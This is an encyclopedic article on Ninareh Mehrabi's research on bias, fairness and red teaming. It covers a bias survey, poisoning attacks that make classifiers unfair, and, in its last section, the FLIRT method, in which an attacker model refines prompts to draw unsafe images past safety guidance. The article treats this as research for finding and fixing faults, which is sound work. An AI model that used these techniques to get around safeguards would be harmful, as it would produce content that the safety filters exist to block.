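# Ninareh Mehrabi's research on bias, fairness and automated red teaming

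## Mehrabi's career and the 2021 survey of bias and fairness

Ninareh Mehrabi is a computer scientist who works on bias, fairness and safety in machine learning. During her doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC), she was lead author of a 2021 survey that catalogued how machine learning systems come to treat people unfairly. She was also lead author of later work, at Amazon and then Meta, on methods that deliberately make models fail so that developers can find harmful behavior before the public does.

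A machine learning system learns its behavior from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank might train one on its past loans and use it to score new applicants. If loan officers used to favor men, the system can learn that preference without anyone intending it. Researchers on algorithmic fairness try to measure and correct such results. They use the term protected attributes for traits, such as gender or race, on which decisions should not discriminate. A common list comes from two US statutes, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and also includes religion, national origin, disability, marital status and age. A system can also cause harm without making a decision. For example, a text generator that keeps portraying people of one nationality as criminals demeans them, which researchers call representational harm.

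### Career

Mehrabi studied computer engineering and computer science as an undergraduate at USC and stayed for a PhD at the university's Information Sciences Institute, where Aram Galstyan and Fred Morstatter advised her. *Cloudwalkers cast highlight*, Gruet's profile of her for the institute, traces her interest in engineering to teaching robots to play soccer and describes her research there as an effort to reduce bias against people with disabilities and people of color. (*Cloudwalkers* is a documentary in which she appears.) She held an Amazon fellowship in 2021–2022, according to her speaker biography at Underline, a site for conference talks. She then joined Amazon as a postdoctoral researcher in Alexa AI and later became an applied scientist at Amazon AGI. Her website still listed the Amazon AGI post in January 2026, but *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated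 12 March, gives her affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a Meta email address. Her website may have been out of date, so she may have moved before January.

Her other published views come almost entirely from co-authored papers, except for an interview she gave as a postdoc to USC's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAIS). In it, she said she cared most about seeing her research have an effect in real applications. She was looking for a faculty job and hoped to run a lab someday, but thought she could also have that effect in industry by getting responsible systems into production. She advised prospective PhD students to follow their interests first, then to keep asking how the work could benefit society.

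At Amazon, Mehrabi's research shifted from systems that make decisions to systems that generate text and images. Red teaming means testing a model by searching for inputs that make it behave badly, so that developers can fix the faults. In automated red teaming, one language model, the attacker model, writes test prompts and sends them to the model under test, the target model. A safety classifier, a model that researchers call a judge in this role, then labels each text or image output as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts or conversations that produce an unsafe output. Attacker models often depend on in-context learning, a language model's ability to follow a pattern from examples in its prompt, called exemplars, without retraining. FLIRT and FERRET, her two main methods of automated red teaming, both depend on in-context learning.

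### The loop of data, algorithms and users

*A survey on bias and fairness in machine learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2021) predates that shift and deals almost entirely with decisions, rankings and predictions. It appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of review articles. Mehrabi and her colleagues define fairness in decisions as the absence of prejudice or favoritism toward a person or group based on inherent or acquired characteristics. Their main example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated African-American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

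Such a result could come from bad data or a bad algorithm, and Mehrabi and colleagues argue that the two reinforce each other through the people who use the system. In their example, a web search engine puts some results at the top of the page, and people mostly click on those. The engine treats the clicks as evidence of what people want and moves the same results up again in the next ranking. After a few rounds, their popularity depends a good deal on where the engine first happened to put them. Mehrabi and colleagues draw this as a loop with three arrows, from data to algorithm, from algorithm to user and from user back to data, and they sort 19 types of bias by arrow.

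| Arrow | Types of bias |
|---|---|
| Data to algorithm (7) | measurement, omitted variable, representation, aggregation, sampling, longitudinal data fallacy, linking |
| Algorithm to user (5) | algorithmic, user interaction, popularity, emergent, evaluation |
| User to data (7) | historical, population, self-selection, social, behavioral, temporal, content production |

Measurement bias, which the survey places between data and algorithm, comes from the choice of what to record. COMPAS used a person's earlier arrests, and arrests among friends and family, as stand-ins for how dangerous the person was. Police watch minority neighborhoods more closely and so make more arrests there, which means that arrest counts partly measure policing. Aggregation bias arises when one model has to serve groups that differ. For example, doctors monitor diabetes through HbA1c, a blood value whose levels vary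 in complicated ways with sex and ethnicity. A single model will fit some patients badly even if every group has an equal share of the training data.

Simpson's paradox is a form of aggregation bias in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, faced a lawsuit because its graduate programs admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Within departments, women were admitted at similar or slightly higher rates than men. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

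Biases that pass from algorithm to user include user interaction bias, which arises partly because people can click only on what a page shows them, and popularity bias, the tendency of systems to promote what is already popular. Fake reviews or automated accounts can manufacture that popularity. Biases that pass from user to data include historical bias, which enters even when sampling is perfect. An image search for female chief executives in 2018 returned few women, at a time when women ran about 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and the survey leaves open whether a search engine should reflect that disparity. Social bias arises when other people's behavior influences our own. For example, someone about to give a product a low rating sees many high ones, decides the low rating is too harsh, and raises it.

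Some types of bias don't clearly fit the arrow they are assigned to. Evaluation bias, for example, means testing a system on an unsuitable benchmark. Mehrabi and colleagues cite two face datasets, IJB-A and Adience, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects had light skin, so a system could score well overall while failing on darker faces. It is hard to see this as an effect of an algorithm on its users, since developers chose the benchmark. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap and say they put each one where they thought it had the most effect. A reader can move some of them without undermining the idea of the loop.

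The loop was less central in the survey's 2019 preprint, where Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues listed 23 types of bias and introduced the loop only afterwards. In the revision, they ordered the list by the loop and removed four entries. They made Simpson's paradox a subtype of aggregation bias and dropped cause-effect bias (taking a correlation for a cause), observer bias (researchers projecting their expectations onto a study) and funding bias (reporting results that please a sponsor). The three dropped types are all failings of people who analyze data or report on it. They may have been dropped because the "users" on the loop are mostly people who click, rate and post, which left no obvious place for analysts.

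### Definitions of fairness

The survey lists ten definitions of fairness, most of them from other researchers' papers, and several of them conflict with each other. Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. Let Y be the true label for a person (for example, 1 if they are qualified), and let Ŷ be the system's prediction, where 1 is the favorable decision.

Demographic parity requires each group to receive favorable decisions at the same rate:

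P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

It ignores Y entirely. Equal opportunity looks only at people who are in fact qualified, and asks that they have the same chance in each group:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1)

This probability is the true positive rate. Equalized odds requires both this rate and the false positive rate, which is the probability of a favorable decision for people with Y=0, to be the same across groups.

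Calibration, which Mehrabi and colleagues list as test fairness, applies to systems that give a score S instead of a yes or no. A given score should mean the same thing whoever receives it:

P(Y=1 | S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=1) for every value s

Counterfactual fairness concerns single persons. A decision is fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person belonged to a different group. With X for what the system observes about the person and U for background factors that stay fixed, the condition is:

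P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U)=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U)=y | X=x, A=a)

The arrow in the subscript means setting the attribute to a given value and letting the consequences follow. Someone born into another group might have had different schooling and jobs, so an analyst needs a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else. The other four definitions require only records of decisions, scores and outcomes.

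Mehrabi and colleagues sort definitions of fairness into types. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are group notions, which compare averages across groups. Counterfactual fairness is an individual notion, as is the rule that similar people should get similar predictions. Subgroup fairness checks whether a group requirement holds across many smaller groups. The survey's discussion of face datasets shows why this matters. Researchers who compared men with women missed how badly systems did on dark-skinned women until they divided each sex by skin tone.

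Fairness through unawareness, one of the individual notions in the list, requires only that the system not use the protected attribute. This is easy to satisfy but weak, because a lender that never sees an applicant's race can still see a zip code, which gives much of the same information where neighborhoods are segregated.

How a case of bias is described depends on the definition of fairness. In the survey's preprint, the complaint about COMPAS was that it gave African-American offenders higher risk scores than white offenders with the same profile, which is close to a violation of individual fairness. The revised text refers instead to higher false positive rates, which violate equalized odds and are a separate problem, since a tool could have either one without the other.

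A small example shows how equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a program, and 50 of the A applicants and 20 of the B applicants are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the qualified people. It meets equalized odds because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. However, it accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails demographic parity.

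Now suppose the program requires parity and accepts 35 people from each group, taking qualified people first. All 35 accepted from group A are qualified, but another 15 qualified people are rejected, so the true positive rate falls to 70%. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants. The program accepts them all, for a true positive rate of 100%, and fills the other 15 places from the 80 unqualified applicants. The false positive rate is therefore 18.75% in group B and 0% in group A. Everyone accepted from group A is qualified, compared with only 57% of those accepted from group B, so acceptance no longer indicates the same likelihood of being qualified in both groups.

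The program can meet both requirements only if it accepts unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, as a lottery would. A group's acceptance rate equals t·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the share of people who are qualified, t is the true positive rate (the share of qualified people accepted) and f is the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people accepted). If t and f are the same for both groups, equal acceptance rates require (t − f)(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) = 0. Here p<sub>A</sub> is 0.5 and p<sub>B</sub> is 0.2, so t must equal f.

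Mehrabi and colleagues report the impossibility result of Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, that no score can be both calibrated and balanced except in highly constrained special cases. Balance, as they define it, requires that qualified people get the same average score in each group, and that unqualified people do too. Suppose a scorer knows only which group each of the applicants above belongs to. It gives everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2. Both scores are accurate, yet a qualified person from B gets less than half the score of a qualified person from A. Better information narrows the gap, but as long as the groups have different shares of qualified people, only perfect prediction closes it. In courts, too, a calibrated risk score can wrongly flag one group more often, so we can't tell from ProPublica's finding alone whether COMPAS was calibrated.

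Mehrabi and colleagues draw the modest lesson that the definition of fairness should suit the application. They also cite other researchers' warning that a fairness constraint can leave a disadvantaged group worse off over time. This might happen in the example if the 15 unqualified people from group B fail a program they should not have entered.

Mehrabi and her co-authors are less careful about differences they think a decision-maker can justify. In a standard dataset of US adults, men earn more on average than women and also work more hours, and the survey treats the part of the gap explained by hours as acceptable and legal. A related definition, conditional statistical parity, compares groups only after allowing for such legitimate factors. But shorter hours may themselves result from unequal treatment, and no statistic can show whether a factor is legitimate.

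### Remedies

The survey groups technical remedies by what the person applying them has access to. Pre-processing changes the training data. In preferential sampling, for example, engineers resample the data until the discrimination is gone, then train an ordinary classifier on the result. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the system minimizes or by imposing a constraint. Post-processing changes the model's answers but not the model, and is the only option for a system bought as a black box. For example, changing the perfect classifier's acceptances from 50 and 20 to 35 and 35 would take places from 15 people in group A and give them to 15 in group B.

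Training can make a skew in the data worse, which is one reason cleaning the data may not be enough. In imSitu, a collection of labeled images, men did the cooking in 33% of the cooking pictures. A model trained on the collection put men in that role only 16% of the time. The researchers who found this wrote a correction that pulls the predictions back toward the training distribution. It removes the amplification but leaves the original imbalance, so whether it counts as a fix depends on the definition of fairness.

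The survey includes Mehrabi's own method, CLAN, for reducing bias in community detection algorithms. These algorithms divide a social network into groups based on who is linked to whom, and they tend to drop people with few links or put them in tiny, irrelevant groups. CLAN first finds communities from the links, then uses other information about the users in the tiny groups to assign them to one of the larger groups.

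### Critics and later taxonomies

Later authors have tried to extend the loop. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) make the most direct criticism in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*. They list more than forty sources of bias across six stages of a research project, from reading the literature to publication, and object that the loop's three arrows leave out two others. Bias can pass from user to user, as when researchers absorb the slant of the papers they read or pass on a slanted account of their own results. It can also pass from data to user, as when an analyst mistakes a correlation for a cause.

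The objection is partly right. The survey has no arrow for the influence of users on users, but it does include social bias, where other people's ratings pull ours upward. Mehrabi and colleagues put it on the arrow from user to data because the altered rating ends up in a dataset. The objection is stronger for bias from data to user. The critics' example is what the 2019 preprint called cause-effect bias, which it illustrated with a company that credits its loyalty program for higher spending when its keenest customers may simply have been the ones to join. The preprint's observer bias and funding bias would also have covered much of what the critics say about research and publication, so their complaint applies more to the finished survey than to the preprint.

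Some of the disagreement is about words. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski define bias as systematic error, and they hold that a real, well-measured difference between populations is not bias, however unfair it may be. On that view, an image search that accurately reflects the scarcity of female chief executives is not biased, though they also list historical bias among the problems of data collection. Their "users" are largely researchers. I think the gap in the loop is best described as the absence of the people who design, test and sell the system. Adding them would also give evaluation bias a natural place in the loop.

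*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps a category for bias that runs from algorithm to user, and it defines algorithmic bias much as the survey does, as bias that the algorithm produces from unbiased data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of research on fair software, sorts bias into user, data and model bias, but it uses "user bias" to mean human influence on the engineering, for example when a team gathers requirements or designs how people will interact with the product. Only 13 of the papers it covers deal with this kind of bias. The review suggests that researchers may think it less critical or find it harder to measure and correct.

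*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on what people mean by algorithmic bias, raises a more basic objection. It argues that the common division into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms confuses where in a system a bias occurs with who, if anyone, is responsible for it. The survey's scheme is similar enough for the argument to apply. In the case of COMPAS, the measurement bias belongs on the loop's arrow from data to algorithm, but police officers made the arrests, a company chose to count them, and courts bought the product and relied on it. The loop can help an engineer decide which part of such a system to repair, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the harm.

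## Experiments on measuring, worsening and explaining unfairness

The survey drew mostly on other researchers' findings. In her own experiments at USC, Mehrabi measured bias in widely used language tools, tested whether an attacker could create bias, and tried to trace unfair decisions to the inputs that led to them.

### Names that software misses

Named entity recognition software finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, a place or something else. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019; two-page version published by a hypertext conference in 2020) tested whether such software misses women's names more often than men's. The researchers took the names on US government baby-name lists from 1880 to 2018 and put each into nine templates. One template is the name alone, and the other eight are short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person"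 or "Charlotte is at school". The correct label is always "person".

The basic error rate is the share of names that a system fails to label as a person. The researchers also split it into names with a wrong label and names with no label. They calculated each rate twice, once counting every name equally and once weighting names by the number of babies who received them:

weighted error for girls = girls whose names the system misses ÷ all girls on that year's list

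The weighted rate is closer to what matters in practice, since a system could fail on thousands of rare names and affect few people. Because every name in the test belongs to a person, demographic parity and equal opportunity both require equal error rates here.

Mehrabi and her colleagues compared five systems: Flair, CoreNLP, and the small, medium and large models of spaCy. On the template "is a person", all five had higher weighted error rates for female names, for every type of error. The unweighted rates showed the same pattern with four marginal exceptions. Among the names of girls born in 2018, the most common one Flair got wrong was Charlotte, which it labeled a location. That year, 12,940 girls were given the name. The five most common female names Flair missed that year belonged to about 39,500 girls, compared with about 20,900 boys for the top five male names.

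Mehrabi and colleagues found that newer versions of software were not always better, a problem they named version bias. spaCy's medium model made more errors in version 2.1 than in version 2.0, and the average increase for female names was twice that for male names. CoreNLP's update replaced some missing labels with wrong ones. For example, the old version gave the name June no label, and the new one labeled it a date.

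They also found a possible cause in the training data. Girls' names make up 62% of the distinct names on the government lists, but only 42% of the listed names that appeared in the training portions of two datasets developers commonly use for this task. The survey calls this representation bias, a type of bias that passes from data to algorithm. But the researchers didn't retrain a system on balanced data, so they couldn't show that the imbalance produced the errors. Confusion with place names may also explain some of them. Flair's top five female errors were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, which are all also cities. If parents name girls after cities more often than they do boys, even balanced training data might leave a gap. The researchers acknowledged that nine templates don't represent real writing and that the names came only from the United States.

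### Stereotypes in stored common sense

Commonsense knowledge bases are collections of everyday facts that developers use to help language software fill in what people leave unsaid. ConceptNet stores facts as pairs of terms joined by a relation, and online volunteers contributed many of them. GenericsKB consists of sentences collected from websites. Some of the "facts" are prejudices. For example, ConceptNet relates "lawyer" to "dishonest".

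Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured representational harm in both collections. They gathered more than 100,000 ConceptNet entries and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that mention any of 329 groups, defined by origin, gender, religion or profession. Their first measure, overgeneralization, is the percentage of statements about a group that are negative, with a separate percentage for positive ones. For a group t, the negative score is:

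O⁻(t) = 100 × negative statements about t ÷ all statements about t

Their second measure, disparity, is the variance of these scores across groups. They also calculated the variance in the number of statements per group, since a collection might contain many statements about the British and almost none about Persians.

Two classifiers labeled sentences as positive or negative. One measured sentiment, the general tone of the sentence, and the other measured regard, the attitude toward the group. The researchers hid the group's name from both to reduce the effect of the classifiers' own biases on the result.

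In ConceptNet, 4.5% of statements were positive or negative by sentiment and 3.4% by regard. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. Negative regard was much higher than average for some groups, reaching 17% for one group in ConceptNet and 100% for one in GenericsKB. The number of statements per group ranged from zero to thousands.

These percentages are rough. Paid workers labeled a sample of statements, and the classifiers agreed with them 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the classifier and the collection. The regard classifier caught most of the statements that workers considered prejudiced, but workers considered only about a third of the statements it flagged as prejudiced to be so. The definition of overgeneralization is also broad, since it includes any positive or negative statement about a group, even one that is true or describes only some members.

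To see whether the bias reached other systems, the researchers tested COMeT, a language model trained further on ConceptNet to generate new facts. It generated claims that Mexicans cause poverty and Muslims cause terrorism. On average, about 25% of its statements about religious groups showed negative regard. In a story generator that also used ConceptNet, negative scores for some religious groups were as high as 60%.

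They then removed every positive or negative entry from ConceptNet and retrained COMeT on the rest. Human raters found 60.5% of the new model's statements neutral, up from 55.8%, but the share they judged to be valid facts fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. The share that the classifiers labelled neutral barely rose, from 62.6% to 63.2% by sentiment and from 78.2% to 78.6% by regard. This suggests that much of the bias came from somewhere else. COMeT started as a version of GPT already trained on a large body of text, and Mehrabi and colleagues didn't test that original model for comparison. The study therefore shows that models built on ConceptNet are biased, but gives little evidence of how much of that bias comes from ConceptNet.

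### Making a classifier less fair on purpose

Most of the biases in the survey's catalog arise without anyone intending harm. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who corrupts part of the training data to make a classifier unfair. Such an attacker might want to discredit a government agency's software or bias loan decisions in their own favor. Earlier research on corrupted data was mostly about attacks on accuracy.

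They proposed two kinds of attack. The influence attack uses optimization to find false records that strengthen the link between the protected attribute and the decision, and a setting controls how much it harms fairness relative to accuracy. The anchoring attack is simpler and faster. It uses misleading records that resemble those of real people in the data, which pulls decisions about similar people in the wrong direction. It has no setting for the balance between the two harms, but it tends to damage accuracy less, so a company that monitors only accuracy might not notice it.

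The experiments used three datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. In German Credit, the classifier predicts whether someone is a good credit risk. In the COMPAS data on defendants from Broward County, Florida, it predicts whether a person will offend again within two years. In Drug Consumption, it predicts whether a person has ever used cocaine. Mehrabi and her colleagues measured each classifier's overall error rate and how far it fell short of demographic parity and equal opportunity.

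They compared their attacks with an existing attack on accuracy and with one that other researchers had designed to harm fairness. The accuracy attack greatly increased errors but had much less effect on fairness, so a model that resists one sort of attack may not resist the other. The influence attack harmed fairness the most, and the anchoring attack harmed it more than the earlier fairness attack did in most cases.

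The threat may be smaller in practice. Some tests used as many false records as genuine ones, far more than most attackers could add unnoticed. The influence attack also chose its records by their effect on the test data, which a real attacker might not have. However, the attacks did have to get past a filter for unusual records. Mehrabi and colleagues left open whether stronger defenses against accuracy attacks would also protect fairness.

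### Tracing unfair decisions to features

Developers of an unfair classifier need to know which inputs are responsible for the unfairness. In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that makes this easier to test. It turns each feature of a person, such as marital status, into a list of numbers and makes its prediction from a weighted sum of these lists. Each feature has an attention weight that determines how much it counts in the sum.

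After training, the researchers set one feature's weight to zero for everyone and ran the classifier again. If the gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favorable predictions, the effect of feature k is:

effect of k = gap with all features − gap with k's weight at zero

A positive number means that the feature makes decisions less fair. The researchers repeated this for every feature, then reduced the weights of the harmful ones. They could reduce these weights partly or to zero, trading accuracy for fairness without retraining the classifier.

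Mehrabi and her colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a known answer. In one test, a useful feature matched the protected attribute 90% of the time and the correct label 70% of the time. Removing the protected attribute had little effect because the useful feature still largely revealed it, as zip codes can reveal race in the survey's example. When they removed the useful feature instead, both the gap between groups and the accuracy fell greatly. In real census data on US adults, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, marital status and family relationship made predictions less fair to women.

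On the census data, the 2021 preprint reports an accuracy of 77% and a gap of 1.2 percentage points after the researchers zeroed every harmful feature. A standard method that adjusts a classifier's outputs did about equally well. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so even a program that predicted a low income for everyone would have nearly the same accuracy and no gap. In the published version, the researchers acknowledged that their method doesn't achieve the best trade-off on this dataset.

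The results were better on short biographies, where the classifier had to tell nurses from dentists. The researchers reduced its attention to gendered words such as "she" and compared this with deleting those words before training. They measured unfairness as the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

| Method | Gap for nurses | Gap for dentists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.1 points | 4.7 points | 95.8% |
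| Gendered words deleted before training | 6.2 points | 3.8 points | 94.6% |
| Less attention to gendered words after training | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 95.1% |

The improvement for nurses is large compared with the variation between runs, but the differences for dentists and in accuracy are small enough to be partly due to chance. *Bias in Bios* (2019), the source of the biographies, gives one reason deletion may work less well. A model trained without gendered words still gave a lot of weight to "she" when the word later appeared in its input, probably because it had learned the meaning from related words.

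The method also tests features one at a time, so it could miss two features that carry the same information, because either can stand in for the other. As written, the algorithm chooses the harmful features using data from the same people it is then evaluated on, which could make its results look better than they would on new people.

### Whether attention explains a model

When Mehrabi began this work, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they usually don't. If the weights explained a prediction, they should match other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction, but neither was reliably true. For one negative film review, a model's attention was on the word "waste", yet shifting it to "was" gave practically the same prediction. Serrano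 and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights. When they trained models to produce alternative weights, those weights were usually a poor guide for a simpler model, which suggests that the original weights captured something real. But they accepted the evidence that attention agrees poorly with other measures.

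Mehrabi and her colleagues sided with the defenders of attention, writing that a body of work including Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply had "proved otherwise". That is too strong, since the reply argued only that the earlier work had failed to rule out attention as an explanation.

Their own method changes an attention weight and measures the effect on the model's decisions. This gives evidence about the model even if a large weight doesn't mark an important feature. Attention also matched another measure of importance more closely in models that, like Mehrabi's, take a weighted average of separate inputs. On film reviews, Jain and Wallace found a correlation of about 0.65 in these simpler models, compared with about 0.37 in models that read words in sequence.

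The criticism applies more strongly to another part of the paper, which highlights the words the corrected classifier attends to, such as "R.N." for a nurse. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a test on similar biographies, of physicians and surgeons. Three people looked at highlighted words and judged that gender had influenced 66% of an ordinary model's predictions. When the researchers trained a model to hide its attention to gender, the same people found no influence, although the model still relied on gender. The highlighted "R.N." is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is fair, and the smaller gap between men and women is much better evidence.

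Researchers have since extended the argument to language models. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of seven models using a score on which anything below 50% counts as misleading. Attention scored 44% for GPT-2 on film reviews and 86% for a Llama model on a test of logical inference. Explanations based on gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output, accounted for most of the misleading cases. That weakens part of the original case against attention, because Jain and Wallace used gradients as one of their standards for judging it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and tests it much as Mehrabi did, by changing attention and watching the model's behavior.

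### Bias tests for large language models

A large language model can answer in free text, so there may be no fixed set of decisions to compare. Many researchers use public tests such as BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text. For example, if a scenario gives no evidence about who drinks, a model asked "Who is a binge drinker?" should answer that it can't tell. But models may have seen the test during training, so a good score could mean that they recognize its format.

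*Breaking the Benchmark* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2025), which Mehrabi co-authored, tested this by rewriting about 2,400 BBQ questions. A language model first made each scenario more concrete, then changed the groups in it, for example from Asians and White Europeans to Africans and Middle Easterners, and finally turned it into a longer, more realistic story. The researchers kept only the stories for which three other models agreed that the question had no answer, about 64%. They also reworded the questions.

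They gave the original and rewritten versions to eight models and counted how often each model picked someone anyway. For well-studied biases (gender, race, religion and nationality), the average rose from 23.8% on the originals to 54.0% on the rewrites. For less-studied ones (age, disability, appearance and socioeconomic status), it rose from 29.6% to 60.8%. The increase varied widely between models. On the well-studied biases, Phi-4 rose from 7.2% to 63.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 5.5% to 18.2%. Most of the eight were small models with downloadable weights, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

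The results show that a good BBQ score doesn't guarantee caution on similar questions. The results are weaker evidence of hidden stereotypes, because the researchers counted any definite answer as biased, even one that went against the stereotype. A model that guessed at random would look very unfair by this measure. The rewriting also changed both the groups and the length of the story, so the models may have guessed more because the stories were longer. Comparing the same stories without social groups would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the groups.

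Some of the stories may have had an answer after all. When two people checked a sample of 600, they agreed with the models' judgments 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the person and the type of bias. Models did worse on less-studied biases, and Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues suggest this is because developers have worked harder on the well-studied ones. But the gap was already about 6 percentage points on the original questions and grew only to about 7 on the rewritten ones, so the rewriting made models less cautious about nearly every group to a similar degree.

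## Automated red teaming with FLIRT and FERRET

The rewritten BBQ questions were still a fixed test, because a model's answer had no effect on the next question. A red teaming method can instead use each answer to decide what to try next. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced such a method at Amazon, called FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming). A later version of the paper (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

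Human testers are expensive, and some earlier automated methods required retraining the attacker model. Mehrabi's own 2022 method searched for phrases that trigger toxic replies by replacing words step by step, which the FLIRT paper calls expensive. FLIRT changes only the exemplars in the attacker's prompt. It also needs only the target model's outputs, so a tester can use it on a model whose inner workings are secret.

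### How FLIRT searches

FLIRT starts from a few seed prompts, written by people, that are likely to draw unsafe output. These are the attacker's first exemplars. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model reads the exemplars and writes a new prompt that follows their pattern.
2. The target model responds with an image or text.
3. Safety classifiers estimate how likely the output is to be unsafe.
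4. If the output counts as unsafe, the program decides whether the new prompt should replace one of the exemplars.

Mehrabi and her colleagues compared several rules for the last step. For images, a prompt's score is the sum of two classifiers' probabilities that its image is unsafe, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the attacker has four exemplars, A to D, with A the oldest. A scores 1.5, B 0.4, C 1.1 and D 0.9, and a new prompt scores 1.2.

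The first-in-first-out rule drops A, the oldest exemplar, even though A has the highest score. After a few successes none of the seeds remain, and the search may drift from what the testers intended. The last-in-first-out rule replaces D, the newest. The other three never change, which keeps the search on topic but limits how far it can improve.

The scoring rule compares the current list with the four lists that would result from replacing A, B, C or D. It picks the list X with the highest weighted sum of objectives:

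Score(X) = λ<sub>1</sub>O<sub>1</sub>(X) + λ<sub>2</sub>O<sub>2</sub>(X) + … + λ<sub>n</sub>O<sub>n</sub>(X)

Each O measures something the tester wants, and its λ sets its weight. If the only objective is effectiveness, with a weight of 1, the score is the sum of the exemplars' individual scores.

| Exemplar replaced | Score of the list |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| A | 3.6 |
| B | 4.7 |
| C | 4.0 |
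| D | 4.2 |

The rule therefore replaces B, the weakest exemplar. A hybrid called scoring-LIFO can replace only the newest exemplar and does so if the score improves, as it would here. If the list stays the same for too long, the program forces a change.

A second objective can reward variety by adding up the dissimilarity between each pair of exemplars. Suppose every pair in the current list has a dissimilarity of 0.5, for a total of 3.0, and the new prompt is almost a copy of A. Replacing B with it would lower the total to 2.5. If variety has a weight of 2, the current list scores 3.9 + 6.0 = 9.9 and the new list scores 4.7 + 5.0 = 9.7, so the program keeps the current list.

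### Results against older models

The main targets were Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator from 2022, and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety guidance. The attacker was GPT-Neo, a language model tiny by today's standards. The researchers ran each rule for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of seeds and averaged the results.

Mehrabi's team compared FLIRT with a few-shot method that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. In that method, the attacker writes 1,000 prompts without feedback. The program then picks exemplars from these, favoring the successful ones, and the attacker uses them to write 1,000 more. Unlike FLIRT, this method doesn't keep improving its exemplars.

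| Method | Success, original | Unique prompts | Success, safest version | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 97.3% | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Few-shot baseline | 33.6% | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |

Scoring had the highest success rate against the original model, but it often repeated prompts, and a repeated prompt can count as a success many times. It still found more distinct successful prompts than the baseline. Since 57.1% of its prompts were unique and only 14.8% were unsuccessful, at least 42.3% were both unique and successful, compared with at most 33.6% for the baseline.

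That advantage doesn't always hold. In a test with another attacker model, BLOOM, against the version with the weakest safety guidance, scoring succeeded 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, or about 39 in 1,000. The baseline succeeded 38.0% of the time, but 95.8% of its prompts were unique, so it found at least 338 different prompts that worked. A developer looking for faults to fix would have learned much more from the baseline. Giving variety more weight reduces the repetition but also lowers the success rate somewhat.

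Of the prompts that succeeded against the original Stable Diffusion, 93.8% also worked on the version with the weakest safety guidance and 54.7% on the version with the strongest. Automatic filters didn't stop all the attacks.

The FLIRT paper tests the method on text using GPT-Neo as both attacker and target, with a classifier that detects toxic language. The best rule, scoring-LIFO, succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the baseline. GPT-Neo is an early model without the safety training that chatbots now get, so this result is weak evidence of how FLIRT would do against a well-defended model.

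A more general problem is that the same classifiers guide the search and score its results. If a classifier flags harmless pictures of raw meat as gore, the program will count prompts for raw meat as successes, and the attacker will write more of them. The final success rate will include the classifier's mistakes.

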